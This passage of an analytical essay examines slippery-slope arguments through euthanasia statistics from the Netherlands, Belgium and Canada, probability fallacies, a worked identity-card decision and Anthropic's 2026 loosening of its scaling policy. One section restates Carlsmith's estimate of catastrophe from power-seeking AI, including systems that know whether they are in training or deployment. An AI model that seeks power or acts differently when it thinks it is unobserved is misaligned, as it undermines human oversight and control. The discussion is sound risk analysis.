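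Three surveys preceded the Dutch euthanasia act, which came into force in 2002, so the act's effect can be tested separately. The rate of life-ending without request fell from 0.7 per cent in 2001 to 0.4 per cent in 2005, and was still below its 2001 level in 2015. This is evidence against a warning that the statute would make the practice more common. But the statute largely confirmed what doctors could already do, so its effect may be a poor guide to what happens when a country first legalises euthanasia.

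Belgium offers a better test because researchers surveyed Flanders, its Dutch-speaking region, in 1998, four years before the country legalised euthanasia. Lewis thought that repeating this survey was the best hope of finding relevant data, and researchers repeated it in 2007 with an identical questionnaire. The rate of life-ending without request was 3.2 per cent in 1998 (interval 2.7–3.8), 1.8 per cent in 2007 and 1.7 per cent in a further survey in 2013.

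Legalisation seems to have made no clear difference to the rate in either direction, and the large increase that opponents feared did not happen. The rate after legalisation was little more than half the 1998 rate, but slightly higher than the 1.5 per cent (1.12–2.01) that a European study found in Flanders in 2001–2002, before the law changed.

### Comparison with countries that had not legalised

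Lewis puts the European results from 2001–2002 alongside a British survey from 2004–2005 and an Australian one from 1996. Of the countries surveyed, only the Netherlands had legal euthanasia on request at the time.

| Country | Life-ending without explicit request (% of all deaths) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.5 | 2.7–4.3 |
| Belgium (Flanders) | 1.5 | 1.12–2.01 |
| Denmark | 0.67 | 0.44–1.04 |
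| Netherlands | 0.60 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Switzerland | 0.42 | 0.25–0.70 |
| United Kingdom | 0.33 | 0–0.76 |
| Sweden | 0.23 | 0.11–0.47 |
| Italy | 0.06 | 0.01–0.29 |

The Netherlands is in the middle for life-ending without request, although its rate of voluntary euthanasia, 2.59 per cent, was far above that of any other European country in the comparison. Australia's was 1.8 per cent. Lewis counts Denmark among the countries with a higher rate of life-ending without request than the Netherlands and the UK among those with a lower one, but the intervals are too wide to support either claim. Belgium's rate is clearly higher than the Dutch one, and Italy's is clearly lower.

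The Australian figure needs particular caution because the survey, like the British one, asked doctors about the most recent death they had attended. Doctors tended to pick fewer sudden deaths than a sample of death certificates would contain, which inflates the share of deaths in which a doctor made a decision that might have shortened life.

Supporters of legalisation have read too much into these figures. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), the Voluntary Euthanasia Society told the European Court of Human Rights that high Belgian and Australian rates might mean that doctors take less care under restrictive laws. Helga Kuhse, who led the Australian survey, has made a similar argument. But Italy and Sweden also banned euthanasia and had low rates. Kumar Amarasekara and Mirko Bagaric, who oppose legalisation, blame the high Australian rate on a failure to prosecute. Lewis answers that British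 prosecutors also rarely brought such cases, yet the British rate was low.

Countries also differ in ways unrelated to euthanasia law. Clive Seale, who carried out the British survey, suggests that the UK's rates are low because it developed palliative care early, and perhaps because family doctors became wary after the conviction of Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered many of his patients. Belgian law gave less recognition to patients' autonomy, which may have made doctors more likely to decide for them. Doctors may also be less willing to admit to ending a life where the law forbids it, even in an anonymous survey.

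The comparison shows that life-ending without request also happens in countries where euthanasia is illegal. It can't show what legalisation would do in Italy, where the rate could rise far above 0.06 per cent and still be lower than the Dutch rate.

### More cases, wider eligibility and unlawful cases

In *Euthanasia Laws, Slippery Slopes, and (Un)Reasonable Precaution*, Klampfer (2019) lists nine trends that opponents predicted and concludes that few, if any, of the catastrophic ones have come true. Keown looks at much the same record and concludes that a slide is under way. They disagree partly because "slippery slope" covers several predictions, and some have proved more accurate than others.

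The number of voluntary cases has risen. Van der Heide and colleagues put euthanasia at 5.3 per cent of Dutch deaths in 2021, and the committees that review each reported case received 9,958 reports in 2024. In Belgium, *Euthanasia in Dementia* gives 24 cases for 2002, when the law was in force for only part of the year, and 822 for 2009. The Belgian federal commission counted 3,991 in 2024.

When the 2015 Dutch figures appeared, BioEdge's *Latest end-of-life statistics from the Netherlands* quoted van der Heide as saying that patients seemed more willing to ask for euthanasia and doctors more willing to grant it. The later increase came from doctors, who granted 55 per cent of explicit requests in 2015 and 67 per cent in 2021, while the share of deaths preceded by such a request went from 8.4 per cent to about 8 per cent. This confirms a prediction that supporters of legalisation could also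 have made. The increase is bad only to someone who already thinks voluntary euthanasia is wrong, so anyone who accepts the first step as harmless in itself can't use it as the bad outcome at the end of a slippery slope.

The warning that more kinds of patients would become eligible has proved more accurate. Dutch doctors reported 12 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2009. By 2017 there were 169, three of them involving advanced dementia. The legal criteria, which require unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, had not changed. Legislators had used open terms to leave room for changing views. According to van der Heide and colleagues, the review committees have gradually given more weight to the patient's own experience of suffering.

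In the Arends case, a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia, who could no longer decide for herself, on the basis of a request she had written earlier. Prosecutors brought their first case under the act against the doctor. After two Supreme Court decisions in the case, the review committees gave doctors more room to interpret such requests. In 2014, Belgium removed its age limit for children who are able to make the decision and are close to death. Since 2024, Dutch rules have also allowed doctors to end the lives of some incurably ill children between the ages of one and twelve. These children often can't make a valid request, so this change comes closest to the outcome in the original warning.

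Klampfer at first plays down the widening, but then explains it by saying that parliaments pass the narrowest law that can survive political opposition, and later remove restrictions that never made much sense. He asks why it should matter which of two patients is dying if they suffer equally and neither can recover. He accepts that this "in a sense" confirms the logical version of the slippery-slope argument. He therefore disagrees with Keown mainly about whether the later steps are bad, the question Douglas raised about our descendants' choices.

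Dutch law and public opinion have not loosened in every respect. In 2020 a member of the Dutch parliament introduced a bill to allow assisted suicide for people aged 75 or over who consider their lives complete, even if they are not suffering. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, and the Royal Dutch Medical Association both criticised the bill, and in 2023 it was still unclear whether a majority would support it. The share of Dutch people who thought that relatives should be allowed to assist a suicide fell from 46 per cent in 2016 to 26 per cent in 2022, which a general decline in respect for life would not easily explain.

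Evidence on unlawful cases comes from the review committees' rulings and the 2021 survey. Between 2017 and 2022 the committees found that doctors had broken the rules in 44 of 42,396 reported cases, or 0.1 per cent. Most often, the doctor had not properly consulted an independent colleague. Keown objects that doctors who knowingly break the law are unlikely to report themselves, and he is right that these rulings can't measure hidden abuse. The survey found that doctors had reported only 83 per cent of assisted deaths. Van der Heide and colleagues say that in most of the unreported cases the doctor did not regard the act as ending a life.

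The death-certificate surveys are better evidence because they don't depend on official reports. They show life-ending without request falling from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent of Dutch deaths between 1990 and 2015. Some of this fall could be due to doctors changing their method or what they call it. Continuous deep sedation, in which a doctor keeps a dying patient unconscious, rose from 8 per cent of deaths in 2005 to 23 per cent in 2021. If even one in fifty of the patients sedated in 2021 received the drugs to hasten death, they would account for nearly half a per cent of all deaths, enough to cancel out most of the fall.

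The bioethicist David Albert Jones points out that abuse after legalisation doesn't prove that legalisation caused it, nor does a fall in reported cases prove that legalisation was harmless. Klampfer partly agrees. He says a proper test would compare each country before and after legalisation and allow for other changes, and he grants for the sake of argument that the long-term effects are still unknown. Attitudes may also have changed before the law did, as the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule suggest about the Netherlands. The change in attitudes would then be a common cause of legalisation and of what followed it.

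### Canada's extension

Canada is a good case for separating these explanations. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), its Supreme Court departed from *Rodriguez* and struck down the ban on assisted dying. The court had far more evidence from other countries than it had in 1993, and it accepted the trial judge's finding that carefully designed rules could protect vulnerable people. The ruling covered consenting adults, whether or not they were dying, who had a "grievous and irremediable" medical condition that caused them intolerable suffering.

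Parliament's 2016 statute was narrower, because it required the patient's natural death to be "reasonably foreseeable". In *Truchon* (2019), a Quebec court struck down that requirement, partly because it discriminated against disabled people who were suffering but not close to death. The federal government did not appeal, and in 2021 Parliament removed the requirement nationwide.

An opponent could say with some truth that the first statute led to the second, because the equality argument needed a law that allowed assisted dying for some patients and refused it to others. The 2016 statute was the first such law for the whole country, although Quebec already had its own, limited to patients at the end of life. But in the federal statute, Parliament was trying to keep a limit that *Carter* had not set. The extension brought the law closer to that 2015 ruling, so to avoid the extension, Parliament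 would have had to defeat the constitutional claim, not just refuse to pass the 2016 statute.

Oregon's experience also suggests that a first statute is not enough to cause later extensions. The state has allowed assisted suicide since 1997 and still limits it to people expected to die within six months. In 2007, Lewis found no sign that it would go on to legalise euthanasia. Unlike the Quebec court in *Truchon*, Oregon's courts have not required the state to extend its law. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the courts' reasoning was a more immediate cause of the extension in Canada than the first statute.

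Public opinion probably helped to widen eligibility. A government that expected voters to object could have appealed against *Truchon*, which was binding only in Quebec. Polls from before and after 2016 would help show how much opinion mattered. Equality reasoning has not removed every restriction. Parliament excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness, at first until 2023, and has since postponed their eligibility to 2024 and then to March 2027.

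The wider law also explains little of the growth in assisted deaths. Health Canada counted 16,499 in 2024, or 5.1 per cent of all deaths. In 732 of these cases, the patient's natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. The rest, more than 95 per cent, would have met the requirement of a foreseeable death that Parliament removed in 2021.

### How large an effect the surveys could miss

About 142,000 people died in the Netherlands in 2002, so the 2001 survey's interval for life-ending without request, 0.5 to 0.9 per cent of deaths, corresponds to roughly 700 to 1,300 deaths a year. If the euthanasia act had led to 100 more such deaths a year, the surveys would probably have missed the increase, but they would very likely have detected an increase of several thousand. The prediction that doctors would routinely kill patients without asking them has therefore been wrong so far, but a prediction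 of a small increase could still be right.

A country considering legalisation can avoid the gap in the Dutch record by surveying its doctors before it changes the law. It should ask the same questions several times, because the rate can move a lot between two surveys without any change in the law, as it did in Flanders. It should continue the surveys after legalisation, ideally alongside surveys in a similar country that keeps its ban.

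## Combining the steps and deciding whether to refuse the first

A chain can be unlikely to reach its end even when there is good evidence for every link, because all the links have to hold. Suppose the warning about voluntary identity cards has three links: many people get a card, officials come to see people without one as a gap in security, and Parliament makes cards compulsory. If each link has a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so someone who finds every link convincing should think the chain only slightly more likely than not.

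Each figure has to be conditional on the steps before it. The last 0.8 is the probability that Parliament acts once cards are widespread and officials see a gap. Someone might instead use the probability that Parliament ever makes cards compulsory, which is perhaps 0.55 if there is a small chance of its happening in some other way. Multiplying by 0.55 gives 0.35, which is too low. It counts the doubts about the first two links twice, because the 0.55 already includes them. (A common cause behind several steps makes this kind of mistake worse.)

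Small errors in the estimates for each link also compound. If each of the three links has a probability of 0.7, the chain has a probability of 0.34, and if each has a probability of 0.9, the chain has a probability of 0.73. Someone who could be wrong by 0.1 about every link should give that range instead of a single figure.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

A chain can't be more likely than any one of its steps, but people often judge that it is. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) recounts that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist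 bank teller is a bank teller.

According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), researchers have found the conjunction fallacy in children, students, experts and people with statistical training. One explanation is that participants understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. But *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) points out that people make the same mistake when they choose between bets, even if probability isn't mentioned.

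Some of these experiments pair an event with a plausible cause or motive for it, and a slippery-slope argument does the same. Compulsory identity cards may seem far-fetched on their own but plausible as the end of a story that begins with voluntary ones. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the fallacy to random error in people's estimates. On this account, it should be most common when an unlikely event is combined with a likely one that makes it much more probable. A slippery slope with a likely first link and an unlikely final outcome can fit that description. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* adds that people's estimate for a combination seems to depend mainly on its least likely part. Someone who judged a chain of three links this way, each with a probability of 0.8, would put the probability of the whole chain close to 0.8 instead of 0.51.

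Writing out every step, which a judge must do to check them, can therefore make a warning too persuasive. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the final outcome separately, before and after hearing the story. The story may justify raising that estimate, because the listener may not have thought of the mechanism. But the estimate for compulsory cards by any route must remain at least as high as the estimate for compulsory cards by this route.

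### Too many stages

The opposite error makes a warning look weaker than it is. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, explains how to make almost any event seem improbable by dividing it into many stages and setting the probability of each one slightly too low. Every figure looks reasonable, but the product is tiny. This is usually called the multiple-stage fallacy, which *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

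If a chain has ten stages, each with a true conditional probability of 0.95, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.60. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 0.8 for anything, and so assigns 0.8 to each stage, would estimate about 0.11.

The forum post also describes the opposite error, which is to list many alternative routes to an outcome and set each probability slightly too high. Volokh's six ways in which gun registration could lead to confiscation could be misused this way. If each had a probability of 0.1 and they were independent, the chance that at least one would lead to confiscation would be 0.47. With only the two that he finds fairly plausible, it would be 0.19.

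### An estimate with six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, multiplied probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He gave the following figures, each conditional on the premises above it:

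| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
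| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent and thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Fairly modest increases in the individual figures can double the total. For example, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent gives 10.4 per cent.

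When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. All these figures are older than ChatGPT, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a current forecast.

Carlsmith discussed several weaknesses of the method. When people estimate the later premises, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. He tried to avoid this with the fourth premise. He reasoned that if the second and third premises hold, people are probably already building dangerous systems that some of them will be tempted to use, so serious damage is much more likely. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise were false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.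 He therefore regarded estimates based on these premises as lower bounds.

The total can also depend on how the forecaster divides the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers closely related claims but lists a further precondition, that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Adding this to the table at 80 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, would lower the total from 5.1 to 4.1 per cent. That would be a mistake if the forecaster had already allowed in those figures for systems lacking this knowledge.

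As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep the two sets of figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The possibility of bias is a reason to estimate the outcome in more than one way, but not a reason to stop multiplying, since some outcomes do require many things to happen.

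To decide whether to refuse a first step, a government needs to know how likely the catastrophe is with the step and how likely it is without it. Carlsmith estimated how likely the catastrophe was but left aside what could lower the risk, so even an accurate total would not be enough to choose which policy to refuse.

### A worked decision

Volokh divides such a decision into three questions: how much you like the first step, how much you dislike the later one, and how likely the first is to lead to the later one. To see how the answers combine, suppose the three links in the identity-card argument now have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 once voluntary cards exist, which gives the chain a probability of 0.10. Suppose there is also a 0.04 chance that Parliament will make cards compulsory for an unrelated reason, such as a terrorist attack, whether or not it has introduced voluntary ones.

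If the two routes are independent, the UK avoids compulsory cards only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.96, or 0.864. Therefore:

P(compulsory | do(voluntary)) = 1 − 0.864 = 0.136

P(compulsory | do(no voluntary)) = 0.04

Difference made = 0.136 − 0.04 = 0.096

The difference is slightly less than 0.10 because the unrelated route would sometimes have led to compulsory cards anyway. If that route had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.04, the difference would be only 0.01.

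If the benefit of voluntary cards is 1 and the harm of compulsory cards is measured on the same scale, introducing voluntary cards adds an expected harm of 0.096 times the harm of compulsory cards. Refusing voluntary cards is better if this expected harm is greater than 1, which means the harm of compulsory cards has to exceed about 10. Two voters can therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about whether to introduce voluntary cards. A voter who thinks compulsory cards would be five times as bad as voluntary cards are good should support voluntary cards, while one who thinks they would be 20 times as bad should oppose them.

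If every link were 0.1 more likely, the threshold would fall from about 10 to about 6, and if every link were 0.1 less likely, it would rise to about 22. A voter who puts the harm at 3 or 50 doesn't need more precise probabilities, because their decision is the same throughout that range. A voter who puts it at 15 needs better evidence, because their decision depends on where in the range the threshold falls.

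In *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, Volokh (2005) answers the objection that voters should judge each proposal on its own merits by arguing that a proposal's consequences are among its merits. His example is someone who wants to bring back Prohibition but refuses to consider that others will start a black market in alcohol. But a voter who is unsure whether the later step would be bad may reasonably treat the first step as an experiment.

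Accepting that a slope exists doesn't commit anyone to refusing the first step. Lister saw some reason to think that same-sex marriage would make legal recognition of polygamy more likely, and he opposed that recognition. He said he would support same-sex marriage even if he knew it would lead to legal polygamy. He thought the benefit of same-sex marriage was greater than the full harm of recognizing polygamy, so no probability of that harm could have changed his decision.

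### Adding a stopping point

Parliament could also introduce voluntary cards and make the slide less likely by requiring every public office to accept other documents, which would give officials less reason to see people without cards as a problem. If this lowers the middle link from 0.4 to 0.1, the chain has a probability of 0.025 and the difference made falls to 0.024. The harm would then have to exceed about 42 to justify refusal. The voter who put the harm at 20 should now support the cards, because the expected harm is 0.48 and the benefit is 1. The voter should still support them if the rule makes the cards less useful and reduces their benefit to 0.7.

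A bright line like this works only while later politicians respect it. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Parliament will repeal the rule before it matters, which would return the middle link to 0.4. The link's average probability is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.19, and the threshold falls to about 22. The same voter should still narrowly support the cards if their benefit is 1, but should refuse them if the rule has reduced it to 0.7. The chance of repeal should also be estimated on the assumption that the cards are already in use, because officials who have come to rely on them will press harder for repeal than officials do today.

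Volokh also treats constitutional rights as stopping points, and these are usually harder to remove. But one of his examples is the right to abortion, which the US Supreme Court ended at the federal level in 2022.

Lister suggests other stopping points for other mechanisms. If the danger is political momentum, legislators can combine measures so that neither side appears to have won outright. If the danger is that people will apply a principle too widely, supporters can defend the first step with a narrower principle. For example, he would justify same-sex marriage by the value of lasting commitment between two people rather than by the broader principle that the state should be neutral about how people live, which would make it harder to refuse to recognize marriages of three or four people.

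### Small probabilities and enormous harms

In the original identity-card example, compulsory cards will probably never be introduced, but a voter who puts the harm of compulsory cards at 20 is still right to refuse voluntary ones. A low probability therefore doesn't make a warning fallacious, though it would be fallacious to claim on the same evidence that compulsory cards were inevitable.

Other speakers argue that an outcome is so terrible that any risk of it is enough reason to refuse the first step. LaFollette calls this the "apocalyptic" version, a term he takes from van der Burg. A warning that nuclear power could cause an accident worse than Chernobyl deserves attention because people know how reactors can melt down. LaFollette compares it with a warning that educating the poor will cause a meltdown. The outcome is just as bad, but the argument is laughable because nobody has evidence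 of a connection.

Without a mechanism, there is no more reason to think that educating the poor raises the risk of a meltdown than that it lowers it, for instance by producing better engineers. A defender of the second warning could reply that the probability is surely not exactly zero, and that a tiny probability of an enormous harm may still outweigh the benefits of education. But that reply works only if education raises the risk, and the size of the harm is no evidence that it does. If education lowers the risk, a worse meltdown is a stronger reason to educate the poor.

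An argument that names a mechanism also needs good reason to think the mechanism would lead to the predicted result. In 1872 the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state. It warned that a rule recognising any marriage lawful where it took place would also let fathers live in wedlock with their daughters, and men with harems. The court had identified a possible mechanism, but gave no good reason to think that later judges could not make exceptions. As Volokh points out, American law now recognises interracial marriages but not harems.

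When nobody can estimate the probabilities, some people defend refusal as a precaution. Klampfer considers this defence of the ban on euthanasia because the long-term effects of legalisation may be unknown. He adopts two conditions from the philosopher David Resnik. The threat must be both plausible and enormous, and the precaution must be reasonable, which includes being effective and proportionate.

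Klampfer concludes that a complete ban on euthanasia fails this test. He sees no good reason to think a society that had started to slide could not stop. He also argues that doctors practise euthanasia secretly despite the ban, and that the ban forces some dying patients to go on suffering after they have asked for help to die. His point about patients is strong, because supporters of precaution often leave out the harm done by refusing. Secret euthanasia is a weaker argument against the ban, because a law that some doctors break may still deter many others.

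Applying Resnik's conditions still requires judging probability, harm and benefit, though with rough ranges instead of exact figures. Precaution is most useful when the final outcome is irreversible but refusal can be reversed. A legislature that refuses to allow euthanasia this year can allow it later, losing only a few years of the benefit. But a later law can't help patients who have already died, and waiting is useful only if somebody will learn something in the meantime.

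### The cost of refusing too often

Fear of a slide can block a policy that most people agree would be good in itself. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency". In the identity-card example without the stopping point, a voter who refuses the cards gives up a sure benefit to avoid a harm that would follow only one time in ten. This is sensible if the harm is 20, but a country that refused every first step on these grounds would lose many good policies.

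Volokh thinks voters might reasonably adopt a presumption against even small changes in areas such as privacy or gun ownership, and drop it only when the benefit is very large. Busy people can't investigate every chain of predictions, so a rule of thumb may serve them better than a careless calculation.

Lister worries that if many people follow such rules, they will sometimes see slopes that don't exist and reject the moderate policy that would have been best. They may also turn occasional allies into permanent opponents. In his example, Abbie and Bill both support same-sex marriage, but only Bill supports polygamy, so they would normally vote together on the first issue. Once Abbie believes that same-sex marriage leads to polygamy, she opposes Bill on both.

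For these reasons, Lister would discourage slippery-slope arguments unless the speaker can describe a plausible mechanism, the expected harm exceeds the benefit by a good margin, and there is no feasible way to remove the slope. The margin allows for the damage these arguments do to political debate. He gives no figure for it, but a margin equal to the benefit would raise the threshold in the identity-card example from about 10 to about 21. Such a margin seems more appropriate for a party leader whose warnings influence millions of people than for someone deciding privately how to vote.

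His condition about removing the slope depends on what counts as feasible. A rule that would make voluntary cards safe is no reason to accept them if Parliament is unwilling to pass the rule.

### Slopes on both sides

Refusing a first step can also start a slide. LaFollette points out that people form habits by failing to act as well as by acting. Someone who skips exercise today is slightly more likely to skip it again. The parents who stay at home to avoid becoming selfish may get into the habit of neglecting each other. He thinks this is far more likely than their spending the children's education money on a cruise. A country that refuses nuclear power may become too dependent on fossil fuels.

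The worked decision assumed that refusing voluntary cards has no such effects. Suppose instead that refusal doubles the chance of compulsory cards by the unrelated route, from 0.04 to 0.08, because ministers who face an emergency have no milder scheme to build on. Introducing voluntary cards would then raise the chance of compulsory cards by only 0.136 − 0.08, or 0.056, and the threshold would rise from about 10 to about 18.

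Refusal could also lead to a different harm. Suppose it creates a 0.05 chance that a few companies will control how everyone proves their identity, and that this would be as bad as compulsory cards. Refusal then reduces the combined risk by only 0.046, so the harm of either outcome must exceed about 22 to justify refusal. If the chance of company control were above 0.096, refusal would never be justified, however bad the two outcomes were.

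Anyone who replies this way is making a second slippery-slope argument and has to support its links too. If neither side can support its links, the immediate benefit of the cards is a good enough reason to introduce them.

### Whether to use these arguments at all

The philosopher David Enoch raised another objection in his 2001 paper *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope*. Lister draws on this paper and on Volokh's response to it. If slopes exist because people reason imperfectly, the same imperfections will make people bad at predicting distant and indirect effects. People who begin by accepting good slippery-slope arguments may therefore end up accepting bad ones. Volokh reports a stronger charge, that someone who accepts one such argument will accept the next, and eventually reject all government power or all change.

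It is better to check Enoch's prediction in the same way as any other than to dismiss his objection because it is a slippery-slope argument itself. He can answer that anyone who accepts such arguments has to take his seriously.

The evidence is against the strong version. In 1785 James Madison urged Americans to "take alarm at the first experiment on our liberties", and they have used similar arguments ever since, yet they still accept police forces, searches and some limits on speech. They do so although Volokh notes that creating a police force has led to a police state in some places. A slide into careless use of these arguments is more plausible. Requiring speakers to state and support each link could stop that slide, but an audience has to enforce the requirement.

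LaFollette advises avoiding these arguments partly because of how audiences respond to them. He thinks people are more easily swayed by a vague slippery-slope argument than by most other kinds of faulty argument, and are least likely to notice missing evidence when they already dislike the first step. He also thinks such arguments encourage a general fear of change. Black Americans and women gained equal rights partly through small steps that opponents had resisted by warning where they would lead.

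These are good reasons to distrust a warning that comes without evidence. LaFollette would replace it with a careful assessment of risks and benefits, and the identity-card calculation is a simple assessment of that kind. But the assessment still needs the chain, because Parliament can't tell from the overall figure of 0.096 that a rule about accepting other documents would remove three-quarters of the added risk. It has to know that the slide depends on how officials treat people without cards.

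## Worked case: small relaxations of AI rules

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, adopted a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It based the required safeguards on what a model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

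Anthropic dropped that general commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic clearly leads every competitor, and the promise holds only while it believes the lead is significant. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched.

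The old pledge also had an exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, the same danger level without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The new policy lets Anthropic reach that level first.

### The warning and its missing steps

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026 that the change would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs" and embolden people who want to press ahead whatever the risk. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, feared a "frog-boiling" effect at Anthropic itself. Engadget explains this as a series of rationalisations leading the company into conduct it once condemned.

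These warnings cover only the start of a slide. Mowshowitz also doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept the pledge at any cost, and he quotes a critic, Oliver Habryka, who thinks the old policy was unworkable. The full slippery-slope argument is therefore a reconstruction:

| Part of the argument | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause | Stated |
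| First link | Other developers weaken their commitments, and Anthropic weakens its own again | Stated |
| Second link | Developers take weaker precautions, such as less testing or poorer security | Supplied |
| Third link | The weaker precautions allow a catastrophe | Supplied |
| Conclusion | Anthropic should have kept the pledge | Supplied |

People discussing AI often leave such steps out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers left 32 per cent of their causal claims unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their claims about current facts.

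### Did other developers follow?

Anthropic's change could spread in two ways. A rival's managers could use it as an excuse, asking why they should accept a limit that Anthropic found too burdensome. It could also give companies and governments negotiating a joint slowdown less reason to believe each other's promises.

The best evidence that developers imitate each other is Anthropic's (2026) report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own in 2023. If companies copy each other's commitments, they may also copy decisions to relax them. But Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, and all three companies faced the same public concern about AI in 2023, so the other two might have adopted such policies anyway.

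Some of the loosening also came too early for Anthropic's decision to have caused it. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The 2025 post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* discusses loosening at several companies. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said the company had done additional ones.

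This timing is consistent with either a common cause or a slide that began elsewhere, in which OpenAI's change made Anthropic's easier. To show that Anthropic's change influenced other companies, a critic would need to find a rival that weakened a commitment after February 2026, and evidence from its staff or documents that Anthropic's decision was a reason. It would also help to know whether companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's loosened them more than other companies did.

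Painter's worry about Anthropic's own later steps is easier to check, because the company publishes every revision. Anthropic gradually loosened some of its rules before version 3.0. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders that its security had to stop.

The revisions since then have been mixed. Anthropic (2026) lists three between April and May. The company stated explicitly that it remained free to pause, gave an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These changes don't form a steady slide, but a gradual one could be hard to see in only a few months.

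### Competition as a common cause

Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer pauses and the others don't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, competition pushes every developer towards looser rules, and would have continued to do so even if Anthropic had kept its pledge.

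However, Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge, so competition as a common cause can explain the timing only if it became fiercer or the pledge became harder to keep. Some evidence suggests that the pledge was becoming harder to keep. Anthropic expected the safeguards for more capable models to be very hard to introduce alone, and it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes RAND's highest security standard as "currently not possible". But Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a forecast that makes its own decision look reasonable.

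Besides competition, Anthropic blames an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model is dangerous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high. Every developer faces this problem, so it could also be a common cause. Engadget links the change to pressure from the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer. This pressure may have contributed, but the order of events is weak evidence that it did, and Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs in that dispute.

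Competition may also have led to the change, and the change may have made competition worse. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says he predicted years ago that competition would erode the companies' commitments. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's public acceptance of the race makes cooperation harder. If so, keeping the pledge would have done some good.

Two future developments would help to separate these explanations. First, if Anthropic gains a clear lead, its policy requires it to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it carried on without making that case, competition could not be the whole explanation. Second, a law might impose the same duties on all companies. If they then stop weakening their policies, competition was probably the main cause. If they keep asking for exceptions, the cost of the safeguards probably mattered more.

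### Overriding state laws

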